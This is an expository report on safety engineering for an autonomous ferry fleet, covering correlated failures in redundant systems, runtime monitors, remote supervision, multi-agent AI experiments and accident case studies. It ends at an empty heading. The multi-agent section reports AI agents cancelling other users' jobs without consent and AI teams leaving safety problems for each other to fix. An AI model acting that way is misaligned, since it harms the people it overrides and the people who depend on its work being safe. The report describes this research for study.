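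Testing cannot show that redundant components fail independently in the most critical systems. Aviation authorities expect some failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

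Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write software from a description. They varied the AI model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures.

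Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. If a ferry company gives two teams the same unsafe docking rule, both will probably program it correctly, so the two versions will produce the same commands and the ferry can still hit the pier.

### Shared errors in perception

Autonomous vehicles often combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on the same street scenes and recorded which of 187,544 objects each one found. The fourth column below shows how many objects both would have missed if their errors had been independent, calculated from the product of the two miss rates.

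| Distance | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both would miss if independent | Both did miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Distant objects are hard for both sensors to detect, which explains part of the overlap in the bottom row. But within every distance band, the sensors also miss more of the same objects than they would if their misses were independent. Within 10 metres, where there is least time to react, the number of objects missed by both is nearly twice what independence would predict. These are misses in single frames, so a vehicle may detect the object a moment later, and better detectors would miss fewer. The second sensor still helps, since LiDAR alone misses 39.8%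 of objects and the pair misses 31.2%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that links the joint error rate to the correlation between two models' errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation, which is 0 if the errors are independent. The camera and LiDAR figures for all distances imply a correlation of about 0.4. Because both detectors miss so much, this correlation raises the joint miss rate by only about half. The effect is far larger for rare errors. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, a correlation of 0.05 gives 51 joint failures in a million demands, the same as in the beta-factor example, and a correlation of 0.4 gives about 400. Rare errors may be less correlated than common ones, but a company that relies on this should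 have evidence for it.

A different design does not guarantee much improvement. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of language models judge whether claims were true. With one technique for reading the models' internal signals, choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another technique, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy also mattered, so choosing a less accurate network just because it is different could reduce safety. Choosing accurate models may not make their errors independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models were, the more their errors tended to match. Both studies tested language models rather than ship cameras, but the formula applies to both kinds of system.

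Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared two ways of adding diversity in a driving simulator. They either ran one network on images from several cameras, mounted 30 centimetres apart, or ran several different networks on the image from one camera. The table shows the average share of detections that every version got wrong:

| Number of versions | One network, several cameras | Several networks, one camera |
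|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.4% |

Changing the network helped more than adding a camera, but the networks had to be very different, because three closely related ones still shared 13.1% of errors. Nagao and Machida measured 4.4% for five networks. If the networks' errors had been independent and each network had the first one's error rate, they would have shared less than 0.1%. The 4.4% applies only if the vehicle can tell which network is right when they disagree. All five were right on only 62.8% of detections, so the benefit depends heavily on the voting rule.

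Some faults affect every sensor before any vote. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay the data, and calibration faults that shift objects' measured positions while each sensor still appears healthy. A camera and a radar use different hardware, but they are less independent if both send their data through one overloaded computer.

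*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors. For example, the ferry's radar works in fog when its camera doesn't, and the camera can detect a kayak whose echo is too weak for the radar. But neither can detect a kayak in fog, even though nothing has broken and the two sensors fail for different reasons.

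### A simple monitor for a complex controller

The second channel can also have a simpler job than the first. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes an arrangement called runtime assurance. A complex controller, which may use machine learning, runs the vehicle. A simpler monitor checks for signs that the vehicle is about to do something unsafe. If it finds any, a switch hands control to a fallback that engineers have verified by conventional means.

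Suppose a ferry can stop within 30 metres. The monitor orders a stop whenever the radar shows an object less than 60 metres ahead, whatever the navigation software commands. Engineers can check such a rule far more thoroughly than a neural network. They can then guarantee that the ferry will stop well short of any stationary object, as long as the radar detects it in time and the monitor, switch and motors work. This guarantee holds even if the navigation software is badly wrong. It does not cover a speedboat that runs into the ferry from behind.

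In aviation, this arrangement can let engineers develop the complex part less rigorously. Civil aircraft functions have development assurance levels from A, the strictest, to E. Under current practice, engineers could develop the monitor and fallback to level A and a conventional complex function to level C. Fenn and colleagues doubt that this works as easily for machine learning. The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions, and no failure of that function may disable the monitor. Engineers may be able to meet the second requirement by keeping the two separate, but it is unclear whether they can meet the first. Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs often use machine learning themselves, so assuring them raises the same problem.

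A simple calculation shows how much the monitor and the fallback each matter. Let p be the probability that the controller does something dangerous on a crossing, d the probability that the monitor catches it in time, and f the probability that the fallback then works:

P(danger remains) = p × [(1 − d) + d × (1 − f)]

If the controller does something dangerous once in 1,000 crossings, and the monitor and fallback each work 99% of the time, about 20 crossings in a million remain dangerous. If the monitor uses the same camera as the controller and therefore catches only half of the dangerous actions, the number rises to about 505. If the monitor still works 99% of the time but the fallback works only 80% of the time, it is about 208.

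Shared sensors are a practical problem, though they do not always make a monitor useless. *Safe Perception* (2022) tested a monitor that applied simple rules to LiDAR data and caught most of the objects that a learned LiDAR detector had missed. However, the rules could not have replaced missing data if the LiDAR had failed, so the paper recommends adding other types of sensor.

A monitor that relies on the controller's own interpretation of the scene has less information to use. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that collisions were harder for such a monitor to predict when the planning software had missed the object, although some warning signs remained. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examined cases where the perception system briefly stopped detecting the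 vehicle ahead. When the vehicle reappeared, the safety controller treated it as new and braked late, and collisions occurred in more than a quarter of the highway runs.

Fenn and colleagues cite an objection to giving the monitor its own sensors. The main system will usually have better sensors and more computing power, so a separate monitor may detect less than the controller it is supposed to correct. The objection is weaker when the monitor has an easier task. For example, a cheap radar that cannot identify a boat may still detect that something solid is ahead.

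The fallback is often harder to design than the monitor, since a ferry that stops may still be in danger. If a blackout stops the navigation computer and the motors together, switching to the fallback does not help. A ferry might then need an anchor that drops without electricity, and a route that stays in water shallow enough for anchoring. Frequent false alarms are also dangerous if each one leaves the ferry stationary in the channel.

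In safety argument templates for a British defence research agency, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide a monitor into guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On the ferry, these guards could check for fog, a frozen camera and an unsafe course, and each might need a different fallback.

### Two links with one power supply

If the ferry's radio and satellite links are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, the ferry is out of contact for about 53 minutes a year. But the two links may share a mast on the ferry, a power supply at the shore centre, or a network that carries both to the supervisors' screens.

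The shared part is in series with the pair of links, because communication needs the shared part and at least one link. If the shared part is down for a fraction s of the time, and each link is separately down for a fraction q:

P(no communication) = s + (1 − s) × q²

Suppose the shared power supply accounts for 0.1 percentage points of each link's 1% downtime. Each link is then separately down about 0.9% of the time, and the ferry is out of contact 0.108% of the time, or nearly nine and a half hours a year. The power supply causes almost nine of those hours. Adding a third link on the same supply would reduce the total by only about 40 minutes, while giving the satellite equipment a separate supply would reduce it by several hours.

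This method is more useful than guessing a value for β, because it helps the company see what to fix. An assessor can trace each link from the supervisor's button to the ferry's motors and list everything it passes through. The list should include the software, since a faulty update to one router can cut off both links, and the weather, since a storm could damage the mast or shake both antennas out of position.

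Average downtime does not show when the outages happen. An hour without contact overnight, when the ferries are tied up, matters much less than a minute during a manual docking. Switching links also takes time. If the satellite link needs 15 seconds to take over, a ferry 40 seconds from a stationary boat loses more than a third of the time it has to get help.

### When a supervisor counts as a second channel

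A remote supervisor can be in series or in parallel with the ferry's own systems, depending on the task. If the ferry cannot dock by itself in a strong crosswind, the steering, the link and the supervisor must all work, so the supervisor adds another way for docking to fail. In open water, where the ferry normally avoids other boats by itself, a supervisor who notices its mistakes is a parallel channel.

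As with controllability, the supervisor earns this credit only if the failure leaves them with a correct picture, a working link and enough time:

| Failure | Can the supervisor act as a second channel? |
|---|---|
| Software mistakes a kayak for driftwood in a clear picture | Yes, if the supervisor is watching |
| Camera picture freezes with open water on the screen | No, unless another source reveals the problem |
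| Both links lose power | No |
| Navigation computer crashes | Only if the stop command can reach the motors without it |
| Steering motor jams | Partly, if the supervisor can still stop the ferry |

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) similarly argues that when groups of AI systems vote on decisions, using different models does not prevent a shared failure if all of them receive the same faulty evidence. The comparison with people is imperfect because a human supervisor may notice that the waves on the screen have stopped moving, but even then the supervisor cannot recognise a boat that the camera never showed.

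Suppose the ferry's software misses a boat in one encounter out of 1,000, and a supervisor who is watching misses one boat in ten. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same boat in 100 out of a million encounters. Now suppose that 40% of the software's misses happen because the picture is bad, and that the supervisor misses 95% of the boats in those pictures. The rate at which both miss rises to 0.001 × (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 440 in a million, so the supervisor corrects 56% of the software's misses instead of 90%. Only trials with real supervisors can establish the true rates. A supervisor busy with another ferry will do worse.

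A camera on the pier would help more than a second supervisor at the next desk, who would see the same bad pictures. The camera's view would not depend on the ferry's lenses or links. If the supervisor used it to spot half of the boats hidden in the ferry's own pictures, the joint figure would fall from 440 to 250. The supervisor would also need a stop command that goes directly to the ferry's motor controls, to act on what the pier camera shows when the navigation computer has crashed.

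## Experiments on remote supervision and command structures

A safety model of the ten ferries needs figures for the supervisors as well as the motors. The ferry examples have assumed that a supervisor takes 25 seconds to understand a situation and three minutes to deal with a request. Experiments can replace some of these assumptions with measurements, although most use simulators or recorded video, and few participants supervise vehicles for a living.

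### Time to understand and take over

Anyone who takes over a vehicle first needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the vehicle, what it is doing and what is likely to happen next. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* measured this by showing 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each 1 to 20 seconds long, and then asking them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. They came closer to the right number of cars after longer clips. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about seven seconds to regain awareness.

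Seven seconds is probably too short for a remote supervisor. A driver who looks up from a phone already knows which car they are in and roughly where it is going, but a ferry supervisor may have been watching another ferry across the harbour.

Schackmann, Dreßler and colleagues (2026), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation*, studied the first few seconds after a remote operator receives a takeover request. They tested 160 people online, 28 of them working train drivers. After each of eight takeover requests, participants watched ten seconds of video showing a remote operator's screens. The reason for the request appeared in the camera view, the train's readings or a notification window, and participants had five seconds to find it. Some participants heard only a warning tone, while others received an alert that directed them to the critical part of the screen. In half of the trials,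 participants also did a demanding visual search task while they waited.

On average, participants identified 5.3 of the eight reasons. The guided alert multiplied the odds of identifying a reason by 2.18, and the search task multiplied them by 0.66. If a supervisor would identify the reason 60% of the time after a plain tone (odds of 1.5 to 1), a guided alert would raise that to about 77%, while adding the search task instead would lower it to about 50%.

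Schackmann and colleagues also asked participants about 16 other details of the scene. People who had been doing the search task answered more of these questions correctly, even though they were more likely to miss the reason for the alert. The task may have kept them attentive but slowed them down when they had to switch away from it. If the ferry company tested only general awareness, it might wrongly conclude that its supervisors should do paperwork between alerts.

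This experiment measured understanding but not the whole takeover, because nobody went on to drive a train. The screens were new to everyone, which may be why the train drivers did no better than the others. A guided alert can only point to a problem that the vehicle has detected.

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, studied a task closer to the ferry supervisors' job. Navigators and video gamers monitored one or three simulated vessels for 5 or 30 minutes, then had 20 or 60 seconds to intervene. They performed worse with three vessels, with less time to intervene, and without decision-support software. Neither group did better overall. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. However, 30 minutes is a small part of a working day, so this result is little evidence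 of how well supervisors would perform late in a night shift.

Giving supervisors more to look at does not always help. In experiments with driving videos, Mutzenich (2022) found that adding a rear-view picture made people's awareness worse (*Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*). If the ferry company adds a camera on the pier, it should check what supervisors stop noticing as a result.

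### Delay on the link

When a supervisor on shore steers a ferry by hand, both the picture and the steering command arrive late, so the supervisor may correct an error that has already changed. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) tested people driving a mobile robot under six levels of delay. The participants slowed down as the delay grew, and the first statistically significant drops in speed and accuracy occurred between 200 and 300 milliseconds. For comparison, *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) used 150 milliseconds to represent a moderate delay on 4G and 5G networks.

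A safety model should not treat 200 milliseconds as a sharp boundary. The delay at which an effect becomes statistically significant depends partly on the number of participants, so smaller delays may also do some harm. Participants in the robot study may have kept slowing down as the delay rose beyond 400 milliseconds, although the study found no significant difference in speed between 400 and 500. The confidence interval for that difference allows a reduction of up to 0.047, close to the upper limit of 0.056 for the step from 200 to 300.

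*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured the delay between a steering command and a real vehicle's response. The delay was usually short but reached 750 milliseconds, and the researchers considered the system safe only below 20 kilometres per hour. In 750 milliseconds, a car travels about 4 metres at that speed and more than 22 metres at a motorway speed of 30 metres per second. A ferry moving at 3 metres per second would travel just over 2 metres, which hardly matters in open water but could matter a great deal beside a pier. The speed limit was a judgement based on about 250 seconds of driving, so another vehicle would need its own trial.

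Part of that delay came from the steering system, and a test of the radio link alone would have missed it, so the ferry company should time the whole path from the supervisor's hand to the ferry's movement. It should also test variable delays, since *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes effective remote driving as nearly impossible when delays are long and variable. An order to hold position is much less sensitive to delay. If it arrives 300 milliseconds late when the ferry is 100 seconds from a stationary boat, almost all of the available time remains. The company could set a strict delay limit for manual steering and a looser one for simple instructions.

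### Vehicles per supervisor

Estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise range from two to 12. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Bogg and Birrell attribute this range to most earlier studies having mixed two jobs, watching the vehicles and intervening. They tested only the watching. Twenty-four people monitored three, five, seven and nine simulated cars, each shown as a video recording, in separate 15-minute trials. Participants had to spot any cars that were stuck and pass them to an imaginary second operator.

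In Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), the participants were experienced drivers with limited monitoring experience. They had the best situation awareness with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage and call for help that the cars did not need. They took 13 seconds to respond on average.

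The paper's abstract reports that people could manage temporary surges of up to nine cars without a significant loss of performance, but the university's summary reports a considerable drop at nine. This disagreement matters for the ferries because two supervisors with five ferries each would match the best result, but when one of them takes over a ferry's steering, the other has to watch the remaining nine.

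Five is also too many for an operator who must intervene as well as watch. Veitch and colleagues found that participants who had to intervene performed worse with three vessels than with one. Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, report that some commercial plans would give one operator more than 30 vehicles, over three times the largest fleet in the Coventry experiment.

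*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), a second analysis of the same experiment, examined what prompted people to act. Participants helped 92% of the time when a car asked for help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. Many of the cars that did not ask needed no help, so these figures are not error rates. But they suggest that supervisors largely follow the vehicle's own assessment, which weakens the case for counting supervisors as an independent safety channel.

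The border around a car's video normally turned amber after the car had been stationary for ten seconds. When Bogg and Birrell removed this alert, participants intervened more often, whether or not the car needed help, although the researchers had expected them to miss more problems. The amber border seems to have reassured participants that the car had detected that it was stationary. More than half of all unnecessary interventions concerned cars that were picking up or dropping off passengers. A message such as "passengers boarding" could prevent many unnecessary interventions by the ferry supervisors and so reduce their workload. But if the ferry had broken down, the same message could discourage a necessary intervention.

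### Estimating human error

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person will fail at a task. Many of its methods come from nuclear power. SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, starts with an error probability of one in 100 for diagnosing a problem and one in 1,000 for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies each figure by factors for conditions such as stress, poor displays or lack of time.

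This approach suits trained staff who follow written procedures in a familiar control room. Thieme and colleagues note that average behaviour is easier to describe for such staff than for car drivers, who differ in age, experience and country. Ferry supervisors fall in between. The company can select and train them, but it cannot write a procedure for every hazard, such as a drifting barge, and they cannot feel the ferry move or hear its engine. Participants in the train experiment missed about one reason in three, so a starting figure of one in 100 looks optimistic. Trained supervisors with more than five seconds should do much better, but the experiment does not show how much better.

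The supervisor's task also depends on what the machine does. A supervisor may be very likely to respond when a ferry requests help, but much less likely to notice when its software has high confidence in a wrong decision and so makes no request. A single error probability for "supervisor fails to intervene" would hide this difference.

Newer methods start from how people think. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's IDHEAS method divides a task into noticing information, understanding it, deciding, acting and coordinating with others. The analyst considers how each of these could fail in the particular situation. For the ferries, this would separate a supervisor who never sees an alert from one who sees it but assumes that a colleague is dealing with it. IDHEAS also separates running out of time from making a mistake:

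P(failure) = 1 − (1 − Pₜ) × (1 − Pₑ)

Pₜ is the probability that the person needs more time than is available, and Pₑ is the probability that they fail even with enough time. Suppose supervisors take 13 seconds to respond on average, as in the Coventry experiment, and have 20 seconds available. If their response times follow a normal distribution, almost none will be too slow when the standard deviation is 2 seconds, but about 8% will be when it is 5 seconds. If, in the second case, supervisors also make the wrong decision 10% of the time, the total probability of failure is 1 − 0.92 × 0.90, or about 17%.

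A safety model therefore needs the spread of response times as well as the average. Analysts can use cognitive methods to decide what to measure, but the measurements must still come from trained supervisors working realistic shifts.

### Teams of AI agents

Machines can also command other machines. Recent experiments have tested this with AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared one agent working alone with a team of nine copies of the same model. One copy, the manager, divided the work among the other eight, which wrote code and could not contact each other directly.

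In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases while costing no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No design could do both, because catching enough cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each, an average of at least $1,445. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases the software caught.

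Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five models from the AI company Anthropic. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent. The gaps were 36 and 35 points for the next two models, and about 1 and 5 points for the other two. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to keep misinformation out of its top 50 articles. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Testing a model alone, or on one team task, would not have predicted how safely its teams performed on another task.

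The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team's safety score, in percentage points, across all five models:

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

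The manager made a coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished software and authorized to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this worked better than having agents review each other's work or telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. But on the news recommender, the lead alone achieved almost nothing. Combining the lead with a written specification was the most reliable approach.

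Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete software, noticed that it would miss patients, and tried to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4. They had not assigned the behaviours at random, so this does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. On the news recommender, the same adjustment reduced the gap by only 2 points.

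The safety score also doesn't penalize excessive caution. Software that treated every patient for sepsis would score 100%, just as a ferry that never left the dock would have no collisions. The ferry company would therefore need to measure delays and blocked channels as well as collisions.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

The agents in those teams shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that worked for different people and had to share something scarce. They compared a single coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. The experiment covered 77 scenarios and up to five models, usually with 20 runs per scenario. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, three of the four settings gave these results:

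| What the users shared | Measure | One coordinator | One agent each, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for testing and merging software changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen on time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, a group order or booking, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

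Larger teams often did less. When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to 16, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. By contrast, agents from OpenAI's GPT and Alibaba's Qwen families cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher overall, despite the harm to those users.

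Better communication did not solve the problem in every setting. Teams sharing a computing budget failed almost completely without messages. But at the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Claude Opus 5 teams did better without messages than with them (81% against 70%). When facts arrived over several calls, those agents failed to book some patients, and for most of these patients at least one agent had all the necessary information by the end.

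The group orders had a timing problem. In 94–99% of completed runs, somebody had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read the message before ordering in only 47–67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Claude Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% in a plain rerun and 47% when only a lead could place the order. A lead did help with the computing budget. Clearer instructions raised the clinic's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the rate with a coordinator.

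### From software agents to vehicles

None of these percentages belongs in a fault tree for the ferries. The agents were language models working with files, calendars and messages. They could usually stop to think safely, whereas a stopped ferry can drift into a pier. A navigation computer that follows fixed rules also does not reason that a problem is someone else's responsibility. The results would be more relevant if the company used language models to assign berths or schedule crossings, but it would still have to test the models on that work.

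The experiments are more useful as a source of hazards to look for. For example, three ferries approaching a dock with one free berth could each keep a safe distance and follow their own instructions, yet together block the channel. Even if they exchange messages, they may have no rule for which goes first. A control structure diagram should show who has authority over the whole harbour, and a trial should check that they use that authority. There is particular reason to doubt the arrangement in which both supervisors are responsible for all ten ferries, because making everyone responsible did not reliably help the software teams.

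The rule about unread messages could also work on a ferry. The navigation computer could check for unprocessed orders before the ferry leaves the dock. The rule would be dangerous during an emergency turn, when waiting for a message could cause a collision. Designers should therefore apply it only to actions that can safely wait.

A single coordinator or lead is a risk because the fleet may come to depend on it. If one shore computer assigns every berth, its failure could leave ten ferries waiting in the channel. The company should switch that computer off during a busy trial and check whether every ferry can still reach a safe place.

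## Accidents, incidents and operating records

The ferry company can only test for failures that somebody has thought of. Accidents show what designers overlooked, or noticed but did not address. Five cases between 2006 and 2026, involving one drone, one test car and three robotaxi services, are documented well enough to compare with the models. In all of them, people had some authority over the machine.

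### A backup console that cut the fuel

On the night of 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone was flying over Arizona for US Customs and Border Protection. Its ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the drone from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked its camera from the other, which was also the pilot's backup.

During the flight the pilot's console locked up, so he switched control to the camera console, which was the backup. *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains why this stopped the engine. Both consoles had the same lever. On the console flying the drone, it opened the fuel valve in the forward position and closed it in the middle. On the camera console, it adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle. Pilots were supposed to follow a checklist that included matching the levers before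 switching. This pilot skipped the checklist, and later said he was in a "hurry", according to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*. The backup console took control with its lever in the middle, which shut off the fuel.

The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The backup console was not showing engine data, and the station used the same warning tone for every fault. He could not tell whether this console had locked up too, so he started the lost-link procedure, in which the drone flies a preset loop until someone restores contact. But without its engine the drone was running on batteries, and to save power it switched off its satellite link and the transponder that reported its position to air traffic control. It sank below the ground station's line of sight and crashed within 100 yards of a house, injuring nobody. Recorded data later showed that the backup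 console had been working. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the problem quickly.

Only the first console failed by itself. The redundancy formula for two consoles in parallel would have given a reassuring result, but it leaves out the switch between them, which caused this loss. The satellite link depended on the engine, so it was not an independent backup either.

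Conventional methods could have found this hazard. A fault tree for "engine stops" would include a closed fuel valve and lead the analyst to the lever. A HAZOP team studying the transfer of control would probably ask what position the second lever was in. People already knew about the problem. The checklist existed because the levers had to match, and in July 2004 a very similar Coast Guard drone had lost its engine after a switch of operating positions, although that crew managed to restart it. The remedy was weak because it relied on a person under pressure remembering a checklist. After the crash, designers proposed blocking any transfer while the levers did not match.

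An assessment of command and control would also have covered what happened next. The lost-link procedure had no way to land the drone, which would circle until it ran out of fuel and then crash somewhere along the route. The NTSB found no standard safety method for choosing routes, and pilots did not know where the drone would go first. Organisational problems mattered too, as the pilot was flying without the instructor his approval required and earlier console lock-ups had not been resolved. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues used a method that traces errors back through an organisation, and identified many underlying errors that the NTSB had not addressed.

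### A test driver who was not watching

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with experimental self-driving software and put one operator in the driver's seat to take over when necessary. The timings below come from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

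| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The software detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle, then at other moments as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent but does not brake hard |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

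The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. Its software had tracked her throughout but had never correctly predicted her path. By the time it recognised the danger, it could not avoid her within its braking limits. The designers had ruled out emergency braking in that situation, even to soften the impact, and relied on the operator, who had about 20 metres left in which to react.

KQED quotes the NTSB's preliminary finding that the car's self-driving system was "operating normally" and had produced no fault messages. An FMEA limited to broken parts would therefore have missed the cause. The broader FMEA that Sulaman and colleagues used, which includes software errors, could have listed "pedestrian misclassified". A HAZOP team could have applied the guide word "no" to the braking command. Neither analysis would have needed unusual foresight, because Uber expected experimental software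 to make mistakes and employed the operator for that reason.

A simple fault tree would have an AND gate joining two failures, the software missing the pedestrian and the operator missing the pedestrian. It would also have shown the effect of Uber's removal of other safeguards. The company had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the crew from two people to one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019).

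The tree would have helped much less in choosing a probability for the operator. Attention fades during long quiet periods, so the operator's reliability partly depends on how well the software usually works. This operator looked away for long periods throughout the trip. The car had a camera pointed at her, but Uber rarely checked the recordings. A control structure diagram would show this as missing feedback from the operator to the company. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, with Uber's weak oversight and risk assessment as contributing factors. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

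### A safety manoeuvre that made the injury worse

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise (2024) filed investigation reports with a California regulator, including a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. At the moment of impact, the car's laser sensors could detect little more than the pedestrian's raised leg. The software located her at the side of the car instead of in front of it, and so classified the collision as a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. The car was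 already in that lane, but its map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software continued the manoeuvre.

The car would probably have stayed where it was if the software had identified a frontal impact or if the map had been right. A fault tree would put the two errors under an AND gate, and an analyst who multiplied their small probabilities would have got a very small one.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) compares the car's actions with those of the remote staff in Arizona. The first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. The remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. It came to rest after 8.8 seconds because the software detected that its wheels were slipping, although it never recognised that someone was underneath. If it had not detected the slipping, the car might have dragged her up to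 100 feet.

The communication link worked, but the remote staff could not have prevented the dragging. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their permission before moving again. A car that waits in a traffic lane may cause another collision, but a delay of several seconds is usually the smaller risk when a pedestrian beside the car has just disappeared from its sensors.

An FMEA of the car's parts would not have found this hazard. HAZOP or STPA could have found it if the team had examined the fallback manoeuvre as critically as normal driving. In STPA terms, "pull over" is an unsafe command when someone is under the car. A team could easily miss that case, since pulling over is supposed to reduce risk. Koopman points out that a "minimal risk condition" is a stable stop, which does not guarantee that the risk is minimal.

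It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first driver's collision. Koopman, using the same report, writes that the car would have missed her if it had started braking when she entered its lane. She was then 21.5 feet ahead, and the car was travelling at 18.4 miles per hour. If the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond, stopping in that distance would require a deceleration of about 0.7 g, which a car on a dry road can normally achieve. The car therefore had enough room to stop, but only if the software had recognised the danger almost instantly.

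Feedback within the company also failed. According to notes from interviews with the remote staff, one saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and another saw the car already pulling over. Yet the first company-wide message about the dragging came from an engineer at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. By then Cruise had issued a press release that did not mention the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later, accusing it of withholding information about what had happened. A control structure that ended with the remote staff would omit the managers who had to decide whether the rest of the fleet was safe to operate.

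### One power cut and hundreds of cars

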